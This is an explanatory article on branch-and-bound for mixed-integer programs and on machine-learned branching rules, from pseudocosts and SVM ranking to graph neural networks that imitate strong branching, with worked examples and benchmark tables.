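# Learned heuristics in branch-and-bound and other exact combinatorial solvers

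## How exact solvers search, and what a heuristic can change

Combinatorial optimisation means finding the best choice among a finite but usually enormous number of combinations. Examples include assigning crews to flights, choosing which power stations to run tomorrow morning, and ordering a van's deliveries. Given enough time, an exact solver returns a provably best choice or a proof that no permissible choice exists. It searches by repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller ones and discarding those it can prove it doesn't need to explore. A hard problem may take millions of splits, and nobody knows a fast way to choose each one well, so solvers rely on heuristics, which are rules that usually help but aren't guaranteed to.

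For decades people have fitted some of these rules to data, and more recently they have trained neural networks to replace them. Because the solver around the trained part keeps its guarantee, exact solvers are an unusually clear case for asking whether training adds an ability or reduces the computation an existing search needs. People ask the same question about language models trained to reason, where it is much harder to settle.

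### Mixed-integer linear programs

Much of the research on learned guidance concerns mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). A MILP asks for numbers x₁, …, xₙ that

maximise c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, subject to Ax ≤ b, with xⱼ a whole number for every j in a given set I.

Each row of the matrix A, with its entry in b, is one linear constraint. Variables outside I may take fractional values. The whole-number variables are mostly yes-or-no decisions, with value 0 or 1. Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues (2024) report in *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* that more than 68% of the problems in MIPLIB, the field's standard test collection, are purely binary.

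The LP relaxation of a MILP is the same problem without the whole-number requirement. It is an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle quickly even at large sizes. Every solution of the MILP is also a solution of its relaxation, so the relaxation's best value is an upper bound on the MILP's.

Suppose we have a budget of 10 and can choose from three projects. Project A costs 6 and returns 13, B costs 5 and returns 11, and C costs 4 and returns 6. We must fund each project fully or not at all, but the relaxation allows fractions, so it funds all of B and five sixths of A, for a return of about 21.8. This proves that no selection of whole projects can return more.

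### Branch-and-bound, step by step

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the standard search method, branch-and-bound, in 1960. It keeps a list of open subproblems, called nodes, and the incumbent, which is the best feasible solution found so far. At the start, the list holds only the original problem, called the root, and there may be no incumbent.

1. Take an open node and solve its LP relaxation.
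2. If the relaxation has no solution, or its value is no better than the incumbent's, discard the node. This is pruning.
3. If the relaxation's solution has whole numbers wherever the problem demands them, it is the best solution that the node contains. Make it the new incumbent and close the node.
4. Otherwise pick a variable that should be whole but has a fractional value v in the relaxation, and split the node into two children. One child gets the extra constraint x ≤ ⌊v⌋ (v rounded down), the other x ≥ ⌈v⌉ (v rounded up).
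5. Stop when no open node remains.

In the budget problem, only A is fractional at the root, so the solver splits on A. With A funded, the relaxation adds four fifths of B and reaches 21.8. Without A, it funds B and C for 17. The solver explores the child with the higher bound first and splits it on B. Funding A without B leaves room for C, and this whole-number solution costs exactly 10, returns 19 and becomes the incumbent. Funding both A and B would cost 11, so that child is infeasible. The solver then prunes the node without A, because its bound of 17 cannot beat 19. The full tree has five nodes and proves that 19 is optimal.

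When maximizing, the solver tracks two values throughout the run. The incumbent's value is a lower bound on the true optimum, and the highest bound among the open nodes is an upper bound on any solution still to be found. The search ends when the two meet. A user who stops it earlier still gets the incumbent and a proven limit on how far its value can be from the optimum.

### Why the answer does not depend on the rule

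In step 4, the solver can pick any fractional variable and still get the right answer, because every feasible solution better than the incumbent always lies in some open node. This is true at the start, when the root contains every feasible solution. It stays true after a split, because no whole number lies strictly between ⌊v⌋ and ⌈v⌉, so each solution of the parent falls into one of the children. It also stays true after pruning, because the solver discards a node only when a proven bound rules out anything better inside. When no open node remains, no better solution exists.

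The argument doesn't depend on how the solver chose the variable. A neural network, a coin toss and a deliberately bad rule all lead to the same optimal value, although they may return different solutions if several are optimal. If the integer variables have finite ranges, even a bad rule can't make the search run forever, because every split shrinks one of those ranges. With n 0-1 variables and nothing else to split on, the tree has at most 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes.

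The proof of optimality requires that splits lose no solution that matters and that pruning use only valid bounds. Gamrath (2013), in *Improving strong branching by domain propagation*, states the condition on splits a little more loosely, requiring only that at least one optimal solution survive. If a trained model's decisions meet these conditions, the only harm they can do is to increase the running time. For example, the solver can safely move a node to the back of the queue because a model predicts that it is hopeless, but it loses the guarantee of optimality if it deletes the node based on that prediction alone.

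Ordinary solvers compute with rounded numbers and small error tolerances, so a result they report as "proven" is not proven in the strict sense. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a new mode of SCIP that works without tolerances. SCIP is the open-source solver used in much of the research on learned branching. In this mode, it can write a certificate for an independent program to check. An "unsplitting" step in the certificate takes a bound that holds in both children and derives it for the parent. Checking this step doesn't depend on why the solver split there.

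SCIP's exact mode also separates the calculations that guide the search from those that prove the result. SCIP's default branching rule runs trial linear programs to compare variables, and in exact mode it still runs them in rounded arithmetic. Their results may decide which variable to split on, but SCIP does not use them to fix variables or tighten their ranges. Hojny and colleagues put the exact mode's current slowdown at around ten times. On the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, with a two-hour limit, it solved 161 runs to optimality, compared with 342 for the default mode.

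### Rules for choosing the variable

Hand-designed branching rules give every fractional variable a score, then split on the variable with the highest score. A common rule prefers the variable whose fractional part is closest to one half, on the idea that it shows the least tendency to round up or down. This rule is hardly better than choosing a variable at random.

Strong branching, which researchers first developed for the travelling salesman problem, measures what a split would do before making it. Let z be the value of the node's relaxation. For each candidate variable the solver builds both children provisionally and solves their relaxations, which gives the values z⁻ (rounding down) and z⁺ (rounding up). The drops Δ⁻ = z − z⁻ and Δ⁺ = z − z⁺ show how far each child's bound tightens. The usual score is their product,

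score = max(Δ⁻, ε) × max(Δ⁺, ε), with ε = 10⁻⁶.

The product favours splits that make progress on both sides. Drops of 5 and 5 score 25, while drops of 9 and 1 score 9. The small ε lets candidates be compared even when one child shows no drop. If a child is infeasible, its drop counts as infinite. Achterberg introduced this score in *Constraint Integer Programming*, the thesis that describes SCIP's design, and found it more than 10% faster than the best weighted sum of the two drops.

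Testing each candidate variable requires solving two linear programs, so a node with 50 fractional variables needs 100 of them to choose one split. In Gamrath's measurements on 147 benchmark problems, testing one candidate took about 40 milliseconds on average, and a typical problem required about 30,000 tests within the two-hour limit.

Pseudocosts let the solver predict the drops from past splits instead of measuring them. Rounding a variable down from v moves it by f⁻ = v − ⌊v⌋, and rounding it up moves it by f⁺ = ⌈v⌉ − v. After each actual split on the variable, the solver divides the observed drop by the distance moved. The averages of these ratios over all past splits with a feasible child are the variable's pseudocosts, Ψ⁻ and Ψ⁺. At a new node, the solver predicts the drops as f⁻Ψ⁻ and f⁺Ψ⁺ and puts them into the same product. For example, if rounding a variable down from 3.25 to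 3 once lowered the bound by 2, the ratio is 8 per unit. If the variable later stands at 5.5, the predicted drop from rounding it down is 4. This calculation takes a few multiplications and doesn't require solving a linear program. A pseudocost is already a small statistical model, fitted anew on every problem. It is least reliable at the top of the tree, where there is no history yet and choices matter most.

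In *Branching rules revisited*, Achterberg, Koch and Martin combined pseudocosts and strong branching in a rule called reliability pseudocost branching. The solver relies on a variable's pseudocosts once it has enough observations in each direction, usually eight. Below that threshold, it runs strong branching on the variable and adds the result to the pseudocost averages. SCIP's version limits the extra computation in several ways. It tests the most promising candidates first, stops after eight tests in a row without a new best, and limits the number of steps spent on each trial linear program. If the trial programs still take up too large a share of the total work, SCIP lowers the threshold, eventually to zero.

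Achterberg compared these rules on ten sets of problems. The figures below show the change relative to SCIP's default at the time, reliability pseudocost branching with a few lightly weighted extra scores.

| Rule | Solving time | Tree size (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +226% | +543% |
| Fraction closest to one half | +219% | +428% |
| Pseudocosts alone | +33% | +98% |
| Full strong branching | +95% | −75% |
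| Reliability pseudocost branching | +6% | +9% |

Full strong branching needed a quarter as many nodes as the default but took almost twice as long, so each node took nearly eight times as long. Machine learning could help by choosing similar branches with less computation. A rule that reproduced strong branching's trees in no time would make the solver about four times as fast as the default, on the crude assumption that nodes otherwise take the same time.

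That figure is probably too generous, because part of strong branching's advantage comes from its trials rather than its choice of variable. When a trial child proves infeasible, the solver can immediately fix the variable to the other side, and the trial isn't counted as a node. A model that only predicts which variable strong branching would choose doesn't gain this advantage. Strong branching's choices can also be improved. *Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information* (2025) reports trees 22–35% smaller on solved MIPLIB problems, using a score that also accounts for how differently the 0 side and the 1 side tend to behave.

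How much the branching rule affects solving time depends on which rules are compared. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026) cites an experiment in which naive branching made solving more than eight times slower on average over real problems. The gap can be arbitrarily large on problems constructed to produce it.

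### One problem, two orders

Suppose a problem has k separate triangles, each consisting of three 0-1 variables, no two of which may both be 1. The objective is to maximise the sum of the 3k triangle variables. The problem also has one more 0-1 variable, a, with the constraint 2a = 1. No whole number satisfies that constraint, so the problem has no solution. The relaxation still has an optimal solution, in which a and every triangle variable equal one half and the objective value is 3k/2, so solving it does not show that the problem is infeasible.

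If the solver splits on a, one child has a = 0 and the other a = 1. Both values contradict 2a = 1, even if the other variables can be fractional, so the search ends after 3 nodes with a proof of infeasibility.

Suppose the solver splits on a triangle variable instead. Whichever value the variable takes, that triangle's share of the relaxation falls from 3/2 to 1 and its variables take whole values. (The linear program also has fractional optima, but the usual simplex method returns a corner point, where these variables are whole.) The node stays open because a can still equal one half, and there is never an incumbent to prune with because no feasible solution exists. After one split per triangle, the tree has 2^k nodes at its lowest level, and each still needs the split on a that would have ended the search at the root. The total is 2^(k+2) − 1 nodes, or 4,095 for k = 10.

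Both orders give the same answer, and with ten triangles the difference in running time is negligible. With sixty, the bad order needs about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ nodes, which would take roughly 146 years at a billion nodes a second. The solver is still guaranteed to finish given enough time, but that guarantee is of no practical use when the search takes this long.

Strong branching picks *a* because its score is infinite under the convention Cheng and Basu (2026) give in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, while every triangle variable scores ½ × ½ = ¼. An actual solver would not branch here, since it closes a node as soon as it finds both trial children infeasible, as Gamrath notes.

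The rules that need less computation do worse here. All the variables equal one half, so a rule that looks for that value cannot distinguish them. Pseudocosts don't help either, because each triangle split lowers the bound by ½ for a move of ½, a ratio of 1, and SCIP's scheme also assigns 1 to a variable without history in this case. The variable a therefore stays tied with the rest all the way down the tree, and the program's tie-breaking order decides between 3 nodes and 4,095. Cheng and Basu prove that tie-breaking can also have a large effect on a family of problems they construct, where two rules with identical scores and different tie-breaking produce 2n + 1 nodes and at least 2^(n+1) − 1, respectively. Even reliability pseudocost branching could miss the variable a at the root if thirty tied triangle variables came before it in the list and the solver stopped testing after eight without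 improvement.

A real solver would resolve this toy case before searching, because its simplification routines would detect that 2a = 1 has no whole-number solution. SCIP also has a component that splits off small independent subproblems and solves them in advance. In practical problems, the decisive variables are harder to identify.

### The other decisions open to learning

Besides choosing which variable to branch on, a solver decides which node to open next, which extra constraints to add and how much effort to spend on finding good solutions early. Scavuzzo and colleagues survey trained models for each of these decisions. SAT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula can be satisfied, similarly choose which variable to assign next.

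Node selection involves a tradeoff between finding solutions and lowering the upper bound on the optimum. Whole-number solutions tend to turn up deep in the tree, which favors following one branch down. This also makes each step faster, because a child's linear program differs from its parent's by a single variable bound. But the upper bound falls only when the solver works on the nodes with the highest bounds, which usually lie near the root. SCIP can combine the two approaches by diving for a while and then jumping back to the node with the best bound. The order affects how many nodes the solver processes only through the incumbent. The triangle problem has no incumbent, so the solver must process every node the branching rule creates, whatever the order.

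A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes part of the relaxation's feasible region without removing any whole-number solution. Cuts can keep the search small when no order of splitting can. For the triangle example without the variable a, Cheng and Basu cite a proof that every tree built by splitting on single variables has at least 2^(k+1) − 1 nodes. With the constraint x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 added for each triangle, the solver needs only the root node. Solvers generate far more valid cuts than they can use, and adding too many slows the linear programs and makes the arithmetic unstable, so the part that can be learned is which cuts to select. Each cut must still be proved valid.

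Early solutions come from primal heuristics, quick procedures that look for a feasible solution and may fail. A good incumbent in the first seconds lets the solver prune nodes it would otherwise have to split. A model can guess such a solution directly because the solver can test the guess against the constraints before accepting it, so a wrong guess wastes only the time spent making and testing it.

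## Learning inside solvers before deep networks, 1971 to 2018

### Pseudocosts as a model fitted during the search

Learning inside exact solvers goes back at least to 1971, when Benichou, Gauthier and colleagues at IBM France introduced pseudocosts in *Experiments in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*. Pseudocosts predict a split's effect from the effects of the solver's past splits. The team had no theory to justify the prediction, but they treated a variable's pseudocosts as constant throughout the tree because, on real problems, values computed at different nodes nearly always had the same order of magnitude.

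The same numbers gave an estimate of the best whole-number solution below a node. For a maximisation problem, the estimate is

E = z − Σⱼ min(fⱼ⁻Ψⱼ⁻, fⱼ⁺Ψⱼ⁺),

where z is the value of the node's relaxation and the sum runs over the fractional variables. The formula rounds each variable in whichever direction costs less and adds up the predicted losses, as if the variables did not affect one another. Suppose z is 100 and there are two fractional variables, one with predicted drops of 4 and 6, the other with 3 and 1. The estimate is then 100 − 4 − 1 = 95. The solver used these estimates to decide which node to open next.

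Benichou and colleagues tested how much the order of the variables mattered by fixing it in advance, using pseudocosts from earlier runs on the same problems. They compared putting the variables with the largest pseudocosts first with putting them last. On two of the four problems, putting them last raised the number of nodes needed to prove optimality from 44 to 110 and from 71 to 143, but barely delayed finding the optimal solution, which took 42 nodes instead of 34 and 68 instead of 65. On the other two problems, the search completed the proof in 36 and 86 nodes with the largest pseudocosts first, but had not found the optimal solution after 250 nodes with them last. Pseudocosts were therefore useful for ordering variables, at least when earlier runs had supplied them.

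Scavuzzo and colleagues point out that MILP solvers routinely collect data during a run and base decisions on it. With pseudocosts, however, people chose the formula, and the solver only fills in the averages. Later researchers used a learning algorithm to determine more of the formula.

### Early neural networks and reinforcement learning

In 1985 John Hopfield and David Tank proposed a neural network for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It has one unit for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour. The connections between units represent the distances and penalise invalid tours, and the units' activity settles into a stable pattern that encodes a tour. Hopfield and Tank set the connections by formula rather than by training. Their network replaces exact search, so it cannot prove that no shorter tour exists, and it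 sometimes settles on a pattern that isn't a valid tour.

Four years later, Ertel, Schumann and Suttner (1989), in *Learning Heuristics for a Theorem Prover using Back Propagation*, trained neural networks to guide the search of a program that proves theorems in propositional logic. They used backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. In a 1990 version, Suttner and Ertel trained a network on earlier proofs to estimate each option's relative chance of leading to a shortest proof. The prover tried the options from most to least promising, so a poor estimate could only lengthen the search, as in branch-and-bound. The network reduced the search effort of a fast prover. *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*, by Loos, Irving and colleagues, describes the model as a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered network, with hand-designed input features.

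In 2001, Lagoudakis and Littman applied reinforcement learning to DPLL, then the most popular complete search method for SAT, in *Learning to Select Branching Rules in the DPLL Procedure for Satisfiability*. DPLL picks a variable, tries one truth value and, if that fails, tries the other. Researchers had proposed several rules for picking the variable, but none was best on every formula. Lagoudakis and Littman therefore trained a model to choose which rule to use at each node of the search tree.

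Di Liberto and colleagues later built a comparable system for MILPs, called DASH. Zarpellon (2020) explains in *Machine learning algorithms in Mixed-Integer Programming* that DASH describes each subproblem by 40 features, finds the nearest of several clusters, and applies the branching rule that a tuning program assigned to that cluster. Computing the features takes time, so DASH switches rules only at every third node in the top ten levels of the tree. It did well against each of its six rules used alone and against random switching. Zarpellon cautions that it is unclear how different parts of the data were used in training, so there may be hidden overfitting to the problems used to develop the system.

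### Choosing a solver and its settings

A model can also make one decision before the search starts. SATzilla, which Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown described in 2008, predicts how well each of several SAT solvers will do on a formula and runs the one it ranks best. This approach, called algorithm selection, won SAT competitions. SATzilla's features range from counts of variables and clauses to measurements taken during short trial runs. Computing them counts towards the total solving time, and some graph-based features take hundreds of seconds. If every available solver is exact, the combination is exact too, but on any given formula it can't beat the best of them.

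Algorithm configuration searches for good values of a solver's parameters, usually for one family of problems. It suits MILP solvers because they have many parameters, which can greatly change running times. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown applied automatic configuration to MILP solvers in 2010.

Zarpellon and her co-authors trained a classifier to decide whether CPLEX, IBM's commercial solver, should convert a problem's quadratic objective into a linear one before solving it. IBM then added the classifier to CPLEX. The classifier chooses once between two established methods, whereas a branching rule must choose among many variables at every node, often thousands of times.

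### Ranking variables during a single run

Before anyone trained a general-purpose model to choose branching variables, some researchers collected information in short trial runs. Zarpellon describes a method by Karzan, Nemhauser and Savelsbergh in which the solver gathers up to 200 combinations of variable values that led to pruned nodes, then restarts and uses them to guide branching. Fischetti and Monaci's backdoor branching makes about ten partial runs to find a small set of variables to branch on first. Both methods must repeat their trial runs for each new problem.

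In 2016, Khalil, Le Bodic and colleagues also collected data anew for each problem, but used it to train a model that imitates strong branching (*Learning to Branch in Mixed Integer Programming*). He, Daumé and Eisner had already used imitation to learn which node to open next (*Learning to Search in Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*). Khalil and colleagues saw room for improvement in variable selection too, quoting a study by CPLEX researchers that found some progress in it since 2002 but "certainly no break-through".

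Their method has three phases, all within one run:

1. For 500 nodes, the solver uses strong branching on up to ten candidate variables per node. It records each candidate's score and features.
2. It fits a ranking function to these records.
3. It stops using strong branching and, at every later node, splits on the candidate that the function ranks highest.

The solver describes each candidate variable by 72 features. Eighteen come from the original problem, such as the variable's objective coefficient and the number of constraints it appears in. The other 54 can change during the search and include the variable's fractional part, its pseudocosts, and statistics on the constraints that hold with equality at the relaxation's solution. The method rescales each feature to lie between 0 and 1 across the node's candidates and adds the products of pairs of features, for a total of about 2,700 numbers.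 The ranking function is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it takes far less computation than solving two linear programs.

For training, a candidate is labelled 1 if its strong branching score is at least 80% of the best score at the node, and 0 otherwise. If three candidates score 25, 21 and 12, the threshold is 20, so the first two are labelled 1 and the third 0. The training algorithm looks for weights that rank every 1 above every 0 at the same node. It ignores the order within each group, because variables that score close to the best are all good choices, and the order of the bad ones doesn't matter for branching. No fast method is known for finding the weights that misorder the fewest pairs, so Khalil and colleagues used SVMrank, a program that minimises an upper bound on the number of misordered pairs. Its approach comes from ranking web search results.

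The experiments ran CPLEX on 84 MIPLIB problems, with ten random seeds per problem and a five-hour limit. Excluding runs that were too easy, too hard or faulty left 523. The averages below are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme runs.

| Branching rule | Unsolved runs | Nodes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX's default | 11 | 46,633 | 499 |
| Strong branching | 129 | 33,072 | 2,263 |
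| Pseudocosts | 66 | 92,662 | 960 |
| Strong branching for 500 nodes, then pseudocosts | 63 | 70,455 | 1,093 |
| Strong branching for 500 nodes, then learned ranking | 52 | 59,223 | 1,059 |

The last two rules build the same tree for the first 500 nodes, so comparing them isolates the effect of the learned ranking. The learned ranking needed 16% fewer nodes than pseudocosts but reduced total time by only 3%, because computing the features raised the average time per node from 15 to 18 milliseconds. Compared with using pseudocosts from the start, the learned method was 10% slower overall, but 28% faster on medium-difficulty problems and 14% faster on hard ones, where the initial 500 nodes of strong branching are a smaller part of the work.

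CPLEX's default rule took less than half as long as the learned method, but on runs that both solved, the learned method needed only 3% more nodes. Khalil and colleagues thought that access to CPLEX's internal data would speed up their feature calculations, but they did not test this.

They also ranked the features by learned weight for each of 57 problems. The average correlation between two problems' rankings was only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They took this as support for training a separate model on each problem, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the features overlap, so two models can make similar choices with quite different weights.

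### Learning from a collection of problems

Training in advance avoids the 500 slow nodes at the start of every run. In *A Machine Learning-Based Approximation of Strong Branching* (2017), Marcos Alvarez, Louveaux and Wehenkel trained a single model on small, randomly generated problems and then used it on others. They designed the features so that their number is the same for problems of any size, and so that reordering the variables and constraints or multiplying all the problem's coefficients by the same factor does not change their values.

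Ratios make features independent of the scale of the coefficients. For example, one feature divides the size of a variable's objective coefficient by the sum of all positive objective coefficients, so doubling every coefficient leaves it unchanged. When a quantity differs between constraints, the method keeps only its smallest and largest values, so the number of features does not grow with the number of constraints. Other features describe the current relaxation and how much the bound changed after earlier splits on the variable. The model therefore has the information that pseudocost branching uses, but can combine it in other ways.

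Marcos Alvarez and colleagues trained a model to predict the strong branching score itself. They solved 75 problems from three families with full strong branching and collected about 70 million pairs of features and scores. Their model averages the predictions of 100 decision trees, each of which predicts a score by comparing features with a series of thresholds. Training took around six minutes and used only 100,000 of the pairs. More data would have made the predictions more accurate, but also the trees larger and each branching decision slower.

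They first compared the rules on 150 new problems from the same three families, measuring how much of the gap between the root's bound and the optimum each rule closed. With the same limit on nodes, the learned rule closed 9% less of the gap than full strong branching and took 85% less time. Reliability pseudocost branching closed more of the gap in less time. On problems with knapsack constraints, which limit a weighted sum of the variables, very simple rules did best because the better choices made by the other rules did not make up for the extra time spent on each one. Within ten minutes, the learned rule and reliability branching each solved 18 of 50 problems, random choice solved 24, and choosing the variable whose fractional part was closest to one half solved 31.

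Marcos Alvarez and colleagues also ran 30 MIPLIB problems to completion, with and without CPLEX's cuts and primal heuristics. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Branching rule | Without cuts and heuristics | With cuts and heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction closest to one half | 7,387 | 357 |
| Full strong branching | 1,597 | 895 |
| Reliability pseudocost branching | 886 | 2,837 |
| Learned rule | 3,023 | 125 |

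With cuts and heuristics, the learned rule and reliability branching both averaged 74 seconds on 27 of the 30 problems. The other three make the learned rule appear more than twenty times as fast overall. Without cuts and heuristics, the learned rule was faster on 11 of the 30 problems, but a few problems gave it a poor average. Marcos Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the problems it handled badly were too large to resemble the training examples. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either rule.

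Marcos Alvarez, Wehenkel and Louveaux also developed a version that learns while the solver runs, in *Online Learning for Strong Branching Approximation in Branch-and-Bound*. It computes a variable's actual strong branching scores until the learned approximation counts as reliable for that variable. As Zarpellon explains, they borrowed the threshold of eight from reliability branching and replaced its pseudocosts with a linear model of many features. On 44 MIPLIB problems, the method was competitive with reliability branching in both nodes and time. Continuing to train the model after it had become reliable for all the variables brought no significant improvement.

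### What the feature lists left out

These methods can handle problems of any size because they reduce each variable to a fixed list of numbers, but the list leaves out most of the problem's structure. Suppose a variable appears in two constraints, each with two other variables. Its counts and coefficient statistics can be the same whether those other variables are the same two in both constraints or four different ones, even though fixing the variable may affect the rest of the problem differently. The designers also had to decide in advance which statistics might matter. They lacked a representation that could grow with the problem and keep the links between variables and constraints.

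The experiments were also run with much of the solver switched off. Khalil and colleagues gave CPLEX the optimal value at the start, disabled primal heuristics and allowed cuts only at the root. This setup is common in branching studies because it prevents the size of the tree from depending on when the solver finds good solutions. But users don't know the optimal value in advance, and in a normal run cuts and heuristics may already remove some of the nodes that a better branching rule would save. In their 2017 study, Marcos Alvarez and colleagues turned off cuts, heuristics and the simplification routines in all but the final experiment.

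In 2019 Gasse and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a graph neural network. *Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch* (Gupta, Gasse and colleagues, 2020) credits this approach with reducing the running time of branch-and-bound.

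## Copying strong branching with a graph neural network

In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse and colleagues (2019) represented each subproblem's relaxation as a graph, which kept the links between variables and constraints that earlier feature lists had left out. They then trained a graph neural network to pick the variable that strong branching would pick. This was the first learned branching rule to beat the hand-designed default of a modern solver with its cuts, primal heuristics and simplification routines still turned on. Much of the later work on learned branching builds on it.

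### A linear program as a graph

The graph has one vertex for every variable and one for every constraint. An edge joins a variable to a constraint if the variable has a nonzero coefficient in that constraint, and there are no other edges. In the budget problem from the first section, three variable vertices (A, B and C) are joined to a single constraint vertex by edges labeled with the costs 6, 5 and 4. The graph can be any size, and listing the variables in a different order doesn't change it.

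Each part of the graph starts with a few numbers:

- A constraint has five features: its right-hand side, how closely its coefficients line up with the objective, whether it holds with equality at the relaxation's solution, its dual value (roughly, how much the optimum would improve if the constraint were loosened a little), and an age counter.
- An edge has one feature, the coefficient, rescaled within its constraint.
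- A variable has thirteen, including its type, objective coefficient, current value and fractional part, whether it stands at one of its bounds, and its value in the incumbent.

When cuts are allowed only at the root, the graph keeps the same shape throughout the tree and the solver only has to update the features. These features include almost no information about the search so far. In particular, they leave out pseudocosts, which SCIP's default rule uses for most of its decisions.

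### Two passes and a choice

The network first converts the features of each vertex into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding. Let cᵢ be the embedding of constraint i, vⱼ that of variable j, and eᵢⱼ the features of the edge between them. Information then travels from the variables to the constraints and back again, in two passes that Gasse and colleagues call half-convolutions:

cᵢ ← f_C(cᵢ, Σⱼ g_C(cᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)), then

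vⱼ ← f_V(vⱼ, Σᵢ g_V(cᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)).

Each sum runs over the edges at the vertex. The four functions are small two-layer networks. The g functions compute a message for each edge, and the f functions combine the sum of these messages with the vertex's existing features. In the budget problem, if g_C multiplied a variable's value by its coefficient, the messages to the constraint would sum to 6 × 5/6 + 5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 10, the amount of the budget in use. In practice, training determines what the functions compute.

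After the second pass, another small network turns each variable's embedding into one number sⱼ. A masked softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

π(j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

where the sum covers only the variables on which the solver may branch. The mask gives all other variables probability zero. The solver splits on the candidate with the highest probability.

Many graph networks average the incoming messages. Gasse and colleagues add them up instead, because an average hides counts, such as how many constraints a variable appears in. Sums can become very large on some graphs, so the network subtracts a fixed mean from each sum and divides by a fixed standard deviation, both measured on the training data beforehand. These choices made no difference on small set covering problems. On problems with four times as many constraints, the solver took 1,593 seconds with averaging,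 1,512 with plain sums and 1,490 with rescaled sums.

One round of message passing, from variables to constraints and back, gives a variable little information about the wider structure. In the example at the end of the previous section, a variable shared its two constraints either with the same two variables or with four different ones. If all those other variables start with the same features, and the constraints do too, this network computes the same result in both cases. A second round would distinguish them. Gasse and colleagues tried more layers, which made the trees slightly smaller, but each decision took longer and total solving time went up. Zhou, Wang and Li point out that networks that pass messages in this way cannot fully represent the structure of a MILP, however many rounds they use, and that the more powerful networks that can are too slow. They prove that a class of networks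 between these two in power is enough to approximate strong branching scores.

### Why a choice is easier to copy than a score

Marcos Alvarez and colleagues had trained their model to predict strong branching scores, and Khalil and colleagues had trained theirs to rank candidates. The 2019 network has an easier task, which is to give the expert's choice a high probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

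L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a* | s),

where θ stands for the network's weights, s is one of N recorded subproblems and a* is the variable that strong branching chose there. If the network gives that variable a probability of 0.5, the example adds 0.69 to the sum. At 0.9 it adds 0.11.

Suppose three candidates score 25, 21 and 12 at one node and 2,500, 2,100 and 1,200 at another. A model trained to predict scores must learn this hundredfold difference in scale, even though it doesn't affect which variable to branch on. If the model minimises squared error, the second node will also dominate its training. The softmax depends only on differences between candidates at the same node, so a network trained to copy the expert's choices can produce identical outputs for both nodes. Copying choices also works with experts that don't give scores. The drawback is that the loss gives the same penalty for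 choosing a variable that scores 24.9 when the best scores 25 as for choosing the worst candidate.

For each family of problems, Gasse and colleagues generated 10,000 random problems and recorded strong branching's choice at 100,000 nodes for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. SCIP's strong branching changes the solver's state as it runs, so they wrote a version that only returns a choice. Training took between 4 and 18 hours per family.

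The table shows the percentage of times each model's first choice had the highest strong branching score. The three earlier models are one by Marcos Alvarez and colleagues, one by Khalil and colleagues, and another ranking method.

| Problem family | Network | Best earlier model | Network with the earlier models' amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 65.5 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 61.6 | 57.3 | 55.0 |
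| Facility location | 71.2 | 68.0 | 69.1 |
| Independent set | 56.5 | 48.9 | 50.1 |

On set covering, one of the network's top five candidates was a best choice 92.4% of the time.

The last column matters because the earlier models could not use all the data. On set covering they learned from about 2,000 nodes, since the ranking method of Khalil and colleagues would have needed more than 500 gigabytes of memory for the full 100,000. When the graph network gets no more data than they do, its lead on the top choice shrinks to about one percentage point or less on three families and disappears on auctions, although it stays ahead when its top five candidates count. Gasse and colleagues therefore overstate the top-choice result when they write that the network still clearly outperforms the others with equal data. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, concluded that the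 improvement came largely from more training data. The graph network's main advantage over its predecessors may be that it can learn from so many examples.

### Smaller trees and shorter times are different things

The four families have since become the usual test set for learned branching:

- Set covering asks for the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every element. The problems have 1,000 sets and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 elements.
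- In a combinatorial auction, bidders name a price for a bundle of items, and the seller wants the most valuable bids that don't sell any item twice. The sizes run from 100 items and 500 bids to 300 items and 1,500 bids.
- Capacitated facility location decides which of 100 facilities to open and which customers each will serve, for 100, 200 or 400 customers.
- Maximum independent set asks for the largest group of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. The graphs are random, with 500, 1,000 or 1,500 vertices.

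Gasse and colleagues trained a separate network for each family, using only problems of the smallest size. They then ran SCIP 6.0.1 on 20 new problems of each size with five random seeds, for 100 runs per size and rule, each limited to one hour. They allowed cuts only at the root, turned off restarts, and otherwise kept SCIP's default settings.

These are the results for set covering. Times are averages in seconds and count an unfinished run as an hour. Node averages cover only the runs that all the compared methods finished. Full strong branching finished no runs at the hard size, so the node averages there cover the runs that all the other methods finished.

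| Branching rule | Easy: time | Easy: nodes | Medium: time | Medium: nodes | Hard: time | Hard: nodes | Hard runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strong branching | 17.3 | 17 | 411 | 171 | 3,600 | – | 0 |
| SCIP's default | 9.0 | 54 | 60 | 1,741 | 1,677 | 47,299 | 65 |
| Graph network | 6.6 | 134 | 42 | 1,450 | 1,490 | 29,981 | 70 |

Full strong branching built by far the smallest trees but was the slowest at every problem size. On medium problems, it needed about a tenth as many nodes as either competitor but took nearly ten times as long as the network.

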